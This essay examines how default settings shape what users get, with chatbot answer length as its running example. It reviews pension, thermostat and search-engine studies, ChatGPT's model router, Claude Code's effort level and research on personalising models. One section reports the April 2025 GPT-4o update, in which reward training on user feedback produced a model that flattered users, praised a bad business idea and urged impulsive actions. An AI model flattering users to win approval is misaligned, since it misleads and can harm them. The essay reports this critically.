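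The company made other changes at the same time, such as letting employees borrow from their pensions and adding investment funds. Carroll and colleagues argue that these changes made joining more attractive, so the true effect of requiring a choice was probably larger. But they couldn't separate that effect from the effect of abandoning paper forms. The first group also believed that anyone who missed the 30-day deadline would have to wait until January, which may have hurried some people into joining. That belief could only explain a gap in the first year, however, and the gap lasted much longer.

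Later research found that automatic enrolment raises saving much less in the long run than early studies suggested. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine companies that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in savings rates, or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Under the assumptions of early studies, the policies seemed to raise saving by an average of 2.6% of pay. The estimate fell to 0.6% when they followed people for longer and accounted for what happened to the money.

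Part of the difference comes from people leaving their jobs rather than overriding defaults. Many employees leave before they are entitled to keep the employer's contributions, and people withdraw 42% of the money in these accounts as cash when they change jobs. But employees who weren't enrolled automatically also raised their savings rates over time, as such employees had at the financial services company.

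Many employees also refused the automatic increases. In 21 pension plans, 43% of employees accepted the increase on the first due date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third. Earlier research had put acceptance at about 85%, but it had mostly counted people who opted out before the first increase was due. Some people apparently leave a default alone until it is about to affect their pay. Acceptance was higher, at 60% to 63%, among customers of the pension provider Vanguard. Choi and colleagues suggest that employees in the 21 plans may have been more aware of when each increase was due.

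Choi and colleagues cite a newer model in which an as-if cost of $250 for overriding a default, far less than Goldin and Reck's $2,000, is enough to explain why so few new employees change anything. In that model, new employees gain little by acting quickly, because they may leave before they can keep the employer's contributions. Even a small obstacle can stop someone from changing a default if they have little to gain from the change.

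### Thermostats

A thermostat is closer to a setting for answer length, because people feel the result immediately and can adjust the thermostat in seconds. In *Testing the effect of defaults on the thermostat settings of OECD employees* (2013), Brown, Johnstone and colleagues changed the default temperature in an office building in winter and recorded the settings employees chose over six weeks. Lowering the default by 1°C lowered the chosen setting by 0.38°C on average, so employees undid more than half of the change. Only 65% of the 0.38°C drop, or about 0.25°C, came from employees' behaviour.

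Brown and colleagues found that lowering the default thermostat setting by 1°C reduced the temperature people chose by more than lowering it by 2°C did. The default also had less effect on people who had often adjusted their thermostats before the experiment.

Defaults also have less effect in other fields when they are expensive to follow. Berger, Kilchenmann and colleagues (2022), in *Large but diminishing effects of climate action nudges under rising costs*, studied more than 11,000 airline customers who could pay to offset the carbon emissions of their flights. Making the offset the default had a large effect even when it cost several hundred euros, but the effect shrank as the price rose. In a British pension trial described in Research Live's *Defaults are not always the silver bullet*, 60% of employees moved to a lower contribution rate when the default was 12% of pay.

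For answer length, this suggests that moving the default from 5 to 4 would change what most users get, while moving it from 5 to 0 would lead many of them to look for a way to change it back. A developer therefore can't assume that a bigger change to the default will have a bigger effect on the answers users get.

### Search engines

The most informative experiment on a digital product concerns search engines. Browsers come with a default search engine, which people can change in the settings. In 2024, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues recruited Americans who used Google or Microsoft's Bing on a desktop or laptop (*Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, 2026). A browser extension recorded their searches, and 1,461 people kept it installed until the experiment ended two months later.

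Hardly anyone in this sample used a search engine other than their browser's default. About 94% used Google on Chrome and about 3% used Bing on Microsoft's Edge, which are the defaults on those browsers. But how often people switched depended on which default they had. Only about 1% of Chrome users had switched to Bing, while about 27% of the small group of Edge users had switched to Google. A low rate of switching can therefore mean that people like the default.

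Allcott and colleagues asked one group which search engine they wanted as their default and showed them how to set it. Only 1.2% of Google users switched to Bing, while 14% of Bing users switched to Google. So most Google users were staying with Google because they preferred it, or at least thought they did.

The researchers offered another group of Google users $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 81% accepted. These people received no further instructions or payments after the two days, yet Bing's share of their searches fell only gradually, to 66% after one week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. Those who stayed with Bing must have known how to switch back, since the researchers had just guided them through the settings page.

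When the researchers asked people in this group why they still used Bing, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort, and 38% said they wanted to keep using it. Some of the 38% had probably changed their minds after trying it. In a third group, people agreed to use Bing for two weeks for a payment and then chose again without one. A third of the Google users who had switched for $10 chose to stay with Bing, compared with the 1.2% who chose Bing without having tried it.

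Many people also cared very little which search engine they used. Offering Google users $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised Bing's share of their searches to 31%, although offering $25 raised it only to 74%.

From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that switching takes negligible effort but that 34% of users never consider it. If Bing were the default on every browser, its market share would rise by 39 percentage points, and users would be worse off by the equivalent of $73 each per year, because many who strongly prefer Google would never switch back. The participants were people who take online surveys for money, and the experiment didn't cover phones, so these figures may not hold for everyone.

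Inattention on this scale would make the choice of default matter much more for the eleven users. If they all override the default whenever it helps, defaults of 3 and 9 both give a total loss of 9. If each user instead has a one-in-three chance of never considering a change, the expected total loss is 16 at a default of 3 (two thirds of 9 plus one third of 30) and about 21.3 at a default of 9 (two thirds of 9 plus one third of 46). The median, 4, gives about 16.3, which is close to the best result. Making the default easier to override wouldn't help users who never think of changing it.

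Allcott and colleagues also simulated a policy in which browsers start with Bing and ask people to choose a search engine after they have used it for a while. This lowered Google's market share by 15 percentage points and left users about as well off as before. A chatbot could similarly wait until a user has read a few dozen answers before asking whether they are too long.

### The average effect and the dispute about it

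*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each compared people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out of it. On average, making an option the default increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations. In studies with a yes-or-no choice, the increase was about 27 percentage points.

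The results varied widely. In 46 of the 58 studies, the default clearly made people more likely to choose the option. Ten studies showed no clear effect, and in two the default made people less likely to choose it. Defaults worked better for consumer decisions than for environmental ones. They also worked better when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo.

An average like this can be too high if researchers publish studies that find an effect and abandon those that don't. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for gaps in the pattern of published results and found, surprisingly, that studies with larger effects seemed to be missing. Adding estimates for the missing studies raised the average to 0.80. They warned that one of their tests for bias is unreliable when results vary as much as these do.

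Other researchers have reached much more pessimistic conclusions about nudges, a wider group of methods that includes defaults, reminders and simpler information. Mertens and colleagues (2022) analysed more than 200 publications and found an average effect of 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data and got 0.04 after that adjustment. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also disputed Mertens and colleagues' conclusion. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes a later analysis that combined 14 earlier ones and again found an effect indistinguishable from zero after correcting for bias.

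The case against defaults in particular is weaker. Maier and colleagues lowered the average effect for the category of nudges that includes defaults from 0.58 to 0.12, but the plausible range was 0 to 0.43, and they called the evidence undecided. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the average was 0.23, and the data favoured an effect by about three to one.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that Maier and colleagues' correction for bias assumes that the true effects of different nudges follow a bell curve. If the curve centres near zero, almost as many nudges must backfire as work. But 91% of the published results are positive, so the method implies that researchers left many negative ones unpublished. The published results would look much the same if few nudges backfired, most did very little and some did a lot, and the data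 can't show which explanation is true. After correcting for selection, Replication Index estimates an average effect of 0.37 for the positive results, with a range from 0.14 to 0.60.

Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that averages over such different studies are meaningless. That seems right for a developer's purposes, whichever correction is best. The average covers decisions as different as organ donation and cafeteria portion sizes, so it can't predict how many people will change the length of a chatbot's answers. The pension and search engine results don't depend on the average, because each compares large groups of people facing the same decision.

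### ChatGPT's model router

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT users generally had to select a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, if they wanted to use one. On a given day, only 7% of Plus subscribers and fewer than 1% of free users used one, according to figures from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted in Willison (2025). GPT-5 came with a router that sent each question to either a fast model or a reasoning model. The shares soon rose to 24% of Plus subscribers and 7% of free users.

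Most people used whichever model ChatGPT gave them, even when they were paying for a choice, so a company couldn't count on many of them to find the better model for a hard question. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* suggests that most users don't know the models differ in what they can do, and that many who do can't tell which one suits a question.

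The figures don't show how many people wanted a reasoning model and failed to select one, because the router chose the model, and some of the people it sent to a reasoning model would have preferred a quick answer. The figures also count people, not questions. If the router sent 2% of questions to the reasoning model, about 8% of people who asked four questions in a day would use it at least once that day. Altman also published the figures shortly after the launch, when many people were probably trying out the new model.

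In December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for free and Go users but kept it for Plus and Pro subscribers. Free and Go users then got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected "Thinking" from a menu. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes a release note in which OpenAI said it made the change "to maximize choice". OpenAI also told Wired that feedback showed these users preferred the standard chat. But according to The Decoder, a source told Wired that the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer.

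If the source is right, some people responded to a default they disliked by using ChatGPT less. A company that only counted how many users changed the setting would miss them. But we can't tell from the episode how much of this was inertia, because the router changed several things at once. Reasoning models were slower, gave better answers to hard questions and cost OpenAI more to run. Gizmodo suspects that OpenAI wanted to save money and expected many free users not to notice which model they were using.

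It would help to know how many free users selected Thinking manually after December. By then they had had four months to see what a reasoning model could do, much like the Google users who had tried Bing. If the share fell back below 1%, either they hadn't valued the reasoning model or they hadn't learned how to get it back, and a short survey could show which.

### Claude Code's effort level

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has an effort level that controls how long the model thinks, and users can change it with a short command. In February 2026 the default for Opus 4.6 was high. Some users complained that the model thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen, so on 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium. In Anthropic's own tests, the model was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks at medium effort.

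According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company had explained the change in a message inside the program, but users soon began reporting that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices at startup and a visible selector to remind people that they could change the effort level, but most users kept medium. On 7 April Anthropic restored the high default, after users said they would rather start with high effort and lower it themselves for simple tasks.

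This is surprising because the users were people who write software, the command to override the default was short, and the program repeatedly showed them notices about it. Evidently, people don't always act on notices they see while working.

Many users may have been content with medium effort, though, since it was faster and nearly as good for most tasks. Anthropic didn't publish the exact share who kept it or how that share compared with the one under the high default. From 26 March, a separate bug also made Claude lose its earlier reasoning, so some users who complained that the model had become less intelligent were noticing the bug rather than the lower effort level. According to Fortune (2026), people on the Pro plan couldn't change the default effort level in Cowork or in the desktop version of Claude.

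### Why people stay with a default

People who keep a default may do so for quite different reasons, and each calls for a different response from the developer:

| Reason for staying | What would get people to switch |
| --- | --- |
| Effort | A quicker way to change the setting |
| Inattention | A reminder when the setting matters |
| Not knowing they can change it | An explanation of where the setting is |
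| Procrastination | A deadline |
| Trust in the default | Learning that the company didn't choose it for their benefit |
| Contentment | Nothing, even after they have tried the alternatives |

The evidence supports all six explanations for keeping a default to some extent. In *Nudgeable, to a degree*, an experiment with heating in university residence halls, some residents kept the default temperature because they didn't believe they could change it. The employees Madrian and Shea studied trusted the default, and most Google users were content with theirs. The company that made new employees return a form gave them both a deadline and a reminder, so its success doesn't show whether they would otherwise have procrastinated or forgotten.

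If people keep a default because switching takes effort, they should override a very bad default much more often than a slightly bad one, as the office workers did with their thermostats. If they keep it because they never think about the setting, its distance from their ideal shouldn't matter. But a very bad default may also attract people's attention, so overriding it more often isn't conclusive evidence that effort was the obstacle.

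Timing is another clue. If effort is what stops people, most overrides should happen early, because someone who knows about a setting but finds it too much trouble to change will probably feel the same next week. The steady return to Google over two months looks more like people remembering to switch at different times. Procrastination can produce the same pattern. A reminder without a deadline would help to separate the two, since it should work mainly on people who forgot.

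A chatbot company could test these explanations for answer length by randomly giving new users a default of 3 or 7. Within each group, some users would see "shorter" and "longer" buttons under every answer, some would get an occasional reminder that they can change the length, some would learn that the company had picked their default at random, and the rest would get no help. If users with the buttons changed the default more often than users with no help, that would point to effort as an explanation. More changes among users who got reminders would point to inattention or ignorance, and more changes among those who knew about the random choice would point to misplaced trust.

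To find out whether users were content with their default length, the company would then have every user try the other length for a week and choose between the two, with neither selected in advance. Users would try both before choosing because people who have had only one setting may prefer it out of habit. If most users in both groups still chose the length they had started with, they would have either grown used to it or never cared much. If most users in both groups chose 3, the answers at 7 would have been too long for most of the users who had kept that setting without complaint.

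## How much do users differ, and can a model learn it?

People who never think of changing a default could still get a setting that suits them if the model worked it out. This can help only if users differ in ways that last from one conversation to the next and the model can detect those differences. In the running example, the developer already knows each user's ideal setting, and these range from 1 to 10. Some of the best evidence on real users comes from people who rated AI answers in 2023, about a third of whom returned two years later.

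### Four models compared blind

In late 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries contributed to PRISM, a public dataset of preferences about AI answers. They filled in a survey, wrote a few sentences about how they wanted an AI model to behave, and then chatted with models from several developers. They gave 68,371 ratings in total, about 46 each.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, used these ratings to train new models and invited participants back in September 2025 to try them. The 530 people who took part came from 52 countries. They compared four models without knowing which was which:

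- The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta.
- The prompted model was a Llama model with a description of the participant in its instructions. The description contained either demographic details alone or also a profile that GPT-4o had written from the person's PRISM data.
- The pooled model was the generic model after further training on everyone's ratings together.
- The individual model had the same further training, but with information about who gave each rating.

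The individual model learns a code for each person, equivalent to ten tokens, and puts it before whatever that person types. Each code is a weighted mixture of components that all users share, so the model can apply what it learns from one person to others with similar tastes. The pooled model has no user codes, so comparing the two models shows how much it helps to know who the user is.

Participants went through the comparison four times. They talked once about anything they liked, once about their values, once about something controversial and once about their emotional wellbeing. Each time, they picked the best of four answers to their opening message, continued all four conversations for at least two minutes, and then rated the models from 0 to 100. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets:

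| Model | Share of first choices | Odds of being chosen, relative to generic | Final rating, relative to generic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual | 31.8% | 1.46 (1.30 to 1.65) | +5.78 (4.47 to 7.10) |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.31 (1.16 to 1.48) | +4.33 (3.00 to 5.65) |
| Generic | 22.0% | 1 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.80 (0.70 to 0.92) | −3.61 (−4.93 to −2.30) |

Pooled training alone produced three quarters of the individual model's gain in ratings. Knowing who the user was added only about 1.5 points out of 100, a statistically significant difference. Among participants who picked one of these two models at the start of the conversation, about 53% picked the individual one, a difference of borderline significance. After the full conversation, there was no clear difference in how often participants ranked each model first.

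The prompted model did worse than the generic one, largely because its answers were the shortest and raters tend to reward length. The individual model still beat the generic one after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, while the pooled model's lead shrank more. So the individual model had probably learned something about its users besides a general preference for longer answers.

### Stating a preference or having it inferred

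Participants' stated wishes changed little in two years, even though the share who used AI models daily rose from 5% to 32%. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants their 2023 statements, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Just under half made edits, mostly small ones. This is limited evidence that preferences are stable, because people may readily agree with a general statement they once wrote, and someone can still want "clear and helpful" answers but change their mind about how long those should be.

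Participants also rated six ways of personalising a model on usefulness, comfort and how much control they would keep. Methods that rely on explicit input, such as stated preferences or ratings of answers, averaged 74.2 out of 100, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer preferences. Chat history fell in the middle, because people thought it useful but felt it gave them less control. They were least willing to have a model use their psychological characteristics or physical responses.

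### What six conversations reveal

An October 2026 reanalysis of the original PRISM ratings by Chen and colleagues helps explain why knowing the user added so little. Chance alone is unlikely to produce the spread they found in how long people like responses to be. In 100 simulated datasets where people had no lasting differences, the test statistic never exceeded 6, while the real data gave 103.

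But these differences are very hard to see in any one person's ratings. Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations into two random halves and used each half to estimate how much the person rewarded each of twelve features. If the estimates were reliable, people who rewarded a feature strongly in one half would also do so in the other, but the correlation between the two halves averaged only 0.02.

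People could differ and still produce this result. When Chen and colleagues simulated people who differed as much as their model implied, with the same number of conversations, the correlation for length was still only 0.044. Participants had a median of six conversations, so each half usually contained about three, and the noise in so few ratings hid the differences.

A standard formula for reliability can roughly estimate how much more data a developer would need. A correlation of 0.044 between halves means the noise in each half has about 22 times the variance of the real differences. Noise variance falls in proportion to the number of conversations, so the two would be equal at roughly 60 conversations per user. A regular user has that many within a few months but rarely rates any answers, while people in PRISM rated up to four answers to each opening message. A company would therefore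 probably need many more conversations or a better source of information.

The evidence for lasting differences depends on the statistical model. A second method with fewer assumptions gave a wide range for the variance in people's taste for length, and that range included zero.

### Predicting which answer someone will prefer

Chen and colleagues then tested whether personal information helps to predict which of two answers someone will rate higher. A simple pooled model was right for 65.8% of pairs. The table shows how much different changes to that model raised or lowered its accuracy:

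| Change to the simple pooled model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add written feedback from the person's other conversations | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Add which AI models the person tends to like | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Add the person's written wishes for an AI model | +0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| Add how important the person finds seven qualities | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
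| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| Use a more flexible pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

A gain of 0.13 points is one more correct prediction in about 770 pairs, while the better pooled model gets one more right in about 90. A developer with limited time should therefore improve the pooled model first. Demographic details made predictions worse, so anyone planning to set different defaults by age or gender should be cautious.

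Participants' written comments gave better evidence of how long they wanted answers to be. Chen and colleagues searched these comments for requests such as "make it shorter". The search found that 7% of people asked for shorter answers at least once and 24% asked for longer ones at least once. These figures are probably too low, because the search missed about four in five of the requests that a human reader found.

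People who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations rewarded length less. For someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations, the estimated benefit of a longer answer falls by 6.16 points, more than the average benefit of 5.56. Few people asked that consistently, so this estimate is partly an extrapolation. When Chen and colleagues used only earlier conversations, which are all a chatbot would have, the relationship was weaker but still clear. Oddly, requests in the same conversation showed no such relationship.

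How people ranked the survey's seven qualities, such as factuality, creativity and helpfulness, didn't predict how much they rewarded length. It would therefore be better for a settings page to ask users how long they want answers to be than to infer it from whether they value helpfulness more than creativity.

### Why these studies could miss large differences

Suppose researchers showed the eleven users only answers at settings 0 and 1. All eleven would prefer 1, so they would seem to agree completely even though their ideals run from 1 to 10. The original PRISM study may have hidden differences in the same way, because it instructed models to keep answers under 50 words.

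The cap also affects the later experiment. Kirk and colleagues trained the individual model on those ratings, so it couldn't learn whether a person likes very long answers. The trained models' first answers averaged 355 characters, or about 60 words, so participants didn't see much variety in length during the test either.

The two studies also aren't independent, because both use the same people's ratings from 2023. A flaw in those ratings, such as the cap, could make personal information look unhelpful in both.

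Kirk and colleagues used small, dated models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and didn't optimise their prompts. They accept that prompting probably works better with the strongest models. Their result is a poor guide to how well a 2026 model would follow a saved preference for short answers.

Finally, participants were paid for sessions that averaged 52 minutes, and they talked to four models at once. They didn't have to act on the answers or read dozens more like them that week. People who find long answers tiring might mind them much less in such a short test. PRISM's sample also skewed toward White, Western and English-speaking participants, so it may understate how much users differ worldwide.

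### Studies that found larger gains

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. Its system learned the preferences of 28 volunteers from the answers each of them picked in 15 pairs. In 15 further choices each, the volunteers preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's ordinary one 67% of the time, with a 95% interval from 57.4% to 76.6%.

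This result conflicts with *PRISM-X* less than it seems to. In that experiment, the individual model beat the generic one at odds of 1.46 to 1, or about 59% of the time, which is within the smaller study's interval. The 53% figure is much lower because it comes from comparing the individual model with the pooled model. The 28 volunteers never compared their personalised answers with those of a model trained on all 28 people's choices, so some of their 67% may reflect improvements that nearly everyone would have liked.

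*Less Is Personal* (2026) tests more directly whether a gain depends on having the user's own profile. It replaced each user's profile with that of another user with similar content. The quality score fell only from 100 to 99.1. A second score measured how much the profile helped the model predict a reference answer. It fell from 0.041 to 0.024 per token, so more than half of that benefit remained with the other user's profile.

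Two other studies found gains, but it is even harder to tell what caused them. In Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, 34 people tried an assistant that offers help without being asked. They more often preferred its personalised responses, and they reported more satisfaction and trust as it adapted to them. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) built a tool that writes research reports tailored to the user. In a first trial, all five participants preferred the tailored reports to generic ones. They had edited their own profiles and approved the changes to each report, so the result supports letting people say what they want more than it supports inferring it.

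### Newer models with memory

Current chatbots mostly personalise by remembering facts about the user. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. With ordinary instructions, people preferred the answer that used remembered facts about them in 38.7% of comparisons and the answer that didn't in 41.9%, and rated the two about equal in the rest. The answers came from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, so outdated models can't explain the result.

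The results depended on how the model used the memories:

| Model or instruction | Preferred with memories | Preferred without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5, ordinary instructions | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2, ordinary instructions | 44.1% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary instructions | 30.7% | 59.5% |
| All three, told to use memories only when clearly helpful | 43.3% | 40.6% |
| All three, told to use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% |

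These figures suggest that a model can have accurate information about someone and still use it badly. They don't show how memory affects a typical request, because the researchers picked the questions for which memories changed the answer most.

Each person's judgements also varied over time. When ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later, they preferred the same answer 68% of the time. This rate is what we would expect if each judgement had an 80% chance of matching the person's settled preference, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. In that case, a model that knew everyone's settled preferences would still mispredict one judgement in five, so no model could remove all of a personalised model's apparent error.

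Longer trials haven't shown large benefits either. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people got relationship advice over five days from a chatbot that either remembered earlier sessions, had a profile from a long survey, or had no personal information. Participants clearly noticed the personalisation, but they didn't find the chatbot any more useful, competent or appropriate. The topic may have mattered, because people asking for relationship advice describe their problem, so even the chatbot without a profile soon had a lot of information about them.

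*MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) describes a four-month trial in which 40 people used an AI diary companion. Giving the companion more memory on top of a summary of past conversations didn't make sessions more satisfying. But when users referred to something from an earlier conversation, sessions in which the companion picked up on it scored about half a standard deviation higher. That comparison covers only 48 sessions and doesn't prove that picking up the reference caused the higher ratings. The result fits the finding that people like personalisation better when they have asked for it.

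### Simulated users

Much of the optimism about personalisation comes from tests without real users. Balepur and colleagues reviewed 31 personalisation papers from a leading 2025 language-technology conference and found that only two included studies with the systems' intended users. More than half used synthetic user data, and a similar number used AI models as judges.

*T-POP* (2025), for example, reports a 94.2% average win rate over the ordinary model for preferences such as "concise" and "verbose". GPT-4o judged which answer better fitted a given preference. This shows that the method can make a model concise, which is useful once a developer knows who wants concise answers. But a real person might want them only on some days, or might ask for concise answers and then rate longer ones higher.

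Kirk and colleagues tested simulated users by having GPT-4o play each of their participants. It reproduced the average popularity of the four models almost perfectly. But when it read a participant's conversations, it identified that person's favourite model only 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance and 69% using the participant's own ratings. In this version of the test, GPT-4o also ranked the pooled model above the individual one, reversing the small difference that a developer would most want to measure.

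When GPT-4o held its own conversations instead, it was right about the favourite only 32% of the time. It ranked the first model in its list as the best in 45% of trials and the last model as the best in 7%. The simulated users also resembled one another much more than real people did, and they kept repeating details from their profiles. A developer who relied on them could underestimate how much users differ and overestimate how easy those differences are to detect.

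AI judges can favour personalisation for its own sake, too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people with clear preferences chose the answer with memories 45% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose it 67% of the time, and a widely available reward model 81%.

Even real data can exaggerate the benefits of personalisation once it has been filtered. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes a test built from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. The researchers kept only people with at least five comparisons, prompts that an AI model rated as suitable for personalisation, and pairs of answers on which automated judges disagreed. Of 13,383 Chatbot Arena users, 131 remained. This test is useful for comparing methods, but it can't show how often personalisation would help an ordinary user.

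### What this means for answer length

The small gains could mean that users mostly agree, that their differences are hard to learn, or that the request already reveals most of what they want. For answer length, the evidence best supports the second explanation.

Agreement among users explains part of the result. Most PRISM participants preferred the longer of several short answers, so a model trained on everyone's ratings could serve them well on length. But participants differed in how strongly they rewarded length, and some asked for shorter answers while others asked for longer ones. The cap on answer length also kept larger differences from showing. These studies are therefore not evidence that nearly everyone has the same ideal length.

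What a user wants also depends on the request. Kirk and colleagues suggest that their pooled model may already have been partly personalised, because people with different tastes ask different questions and the model can learn what suits each kind. Fitting the length of an answer to the request could help a great deal, because one person's taste for length varies so much between conversations. But when Chen and colleagues accounted for the length of people's messages and the type of conversation, the estimated spread between people barely changed, so those two factors, at least, don't explain the lasting differences. To test whether the rest of the request does, researchers could have people rate answers to one another's questions, so that everyone reacts to identical wording.

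Suppose a developer wants to adjust the dial automatically, and six conversations suggest that a user's ideal setting is 9, while the average user's is 5. If this estimate is as unreliable as the estimates of how much people reward length, only about 8% of the variation in such estimates reflects real differences between users. The best guess is then 5 plus 8% of the difference, or about 5.3, so the user should get almost the same setting as everyone else. After 60 such conversations, the best guess would be about 7. A developer who moved the user straight to 9 after six conversations would often be wrong, and in the running example the loss from a wrong guess is about twice the gain from a right one.

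An explicit request is a much better reason to change a user's setting than an inference about what they want. A user who has typed "shorter" in several conversations has given the developer direct evidence about length, and people find this method more acceptable than inference. The chatbot could offer to save that preference and otherwise keep the shared default, adjusted to the request. A company with hundreds of conversations from each user might eventually infer ideal lengths well enough to do better, but it would have to show, with real users, that its personal settings beat a good pooled model.

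## Do ratings and usage show which setting serves users?

A developer who estimates users' ideal settings from ratings, comparisons and continued use can choose a setting that serves them badly, even if everyone rates honestly. Users may miss an answer's errors, like an answer at first but think worse of it later, or like a setting only because they are used to it. OpenAI released a new default for ChatGPT in April 2025 because ratings and usage figures were positive, then withdrew it within days.

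### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI trained it to write answers that score highly on several reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that these signals cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For the April update, the company added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

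Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer has the higher combined score as long as user feedback has less than a third of the total weight. If feedback starts at 10% and two changes each add 15 percentage points, the honest answer stays ahead after either change alone. Both changes together raise the weight to 40%, which puts the flattering answer ahead.

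OpenAI's automated tests of the new model generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users to see how they respond, users seemed to like the model. They were also more likely to come back daily, according to employees interviewed for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). None of the tests required for a launch measured flattery. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched the model because users had responded well.

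The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained right away. When one mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI acknowledged that the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

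In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. It also said that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". It promised to let users choose from several default personalities and to look for ways to give the public more influence over the shared default.

It isn't clear that most users disliked the update. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and the people in the A/B test had preferred the new version. In *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (Nolan, 2025), the journalist Kelsey Piper guessed that users prefer flattering answers in a side-by-side comparison but hate flattery when it is everywhere. To test this, OpenAI would have needed ratings from the same users at the start and again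 some weeks later. If most of them had still liked the flattery, a majority vote would have kept the update. The case for withdrawing it would then rest on accuracy and harm, because a model that praises a bad business plan misleads its user even if the user enjoys the praise.

Some people enjoy praise that they don't believe. One woman interviewed in TechRadar's *'I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits'* considers ChatGPT too sycophantic to trust but likes its approval even while rolling her eyes. Another sent an AI model a photo of the night sky and found that its enthusiasm made her more excited about being curious. The enthusiasm was harmless there, but the same tone could hurt her badly if she asked about a business plan.

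### Longer answers and missed errors

Raters tend to prefer longer answers, and even a slight preference can become a strong one when answers differ greatly in length. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time when it is twice as long. In the standard formula for preference training, each doubling of length then adds 0.2 to an answer's score. If the pattern continues, an 800-word answer scores 0.8 more than an equally good 50-word one, and raters would choose it 69% of the time.

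Longer answers often deserve some of their advantage in ratings because they cover more. But a rater comparing two answers can easily see that one makes a point the other leaves out, and may find it much harder to check whether that point is true.

In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) found that experts also tend to prefer longer answers. They analysed 26,804 blind comparisons of AI answers to medical questions by more than 700 clinicians. The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to 2 on accuracy and other qualities, with negative scores for clinically meaningful failures. About 50% of accuracy ratings for longer answers were negative, compared with 24% for shorter ones, though the longer answers may have addressed harder cases.

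Elhassan and colleagues report that the models clinicians preferred tended to do worse on safety. The most popular model failed on harmlessness in 18% of ratings, and the runner-up in 7.2%. This is weak evidence that clinicians' preferences favour unsafe answers. Different models were given different cases, and some had to interpret heart traces, where 87% of accuracy ratings were failures. The paper reports a fairly strong correlation of 0.61 between popularity and harmlessness failures, but the correlation is close to zero across the twelve models whose failure rates it gives.

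Individual votes suggest that preference and safety usually go together. In 5,168 comparisons with more complete ratings, clinicians chose the answer they had scored as more accurate 61% of the time and the less accurate one 2% of the time, and they had scored the two equally in the other 37%. The results for harmlessness were similar. Length, clarity and completeness predicted votes slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did, but completeness is an important quality in medical advice.

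However, these figures can't show how often clinicians missed errors, because the same person voted on the answers and scored them. A clinician who overlooks a wrong dose may prefer that answer and score it as accurate. To find such errors, a second clinician would have to check the answers against medical guidelines without knowing which one the first preferred.

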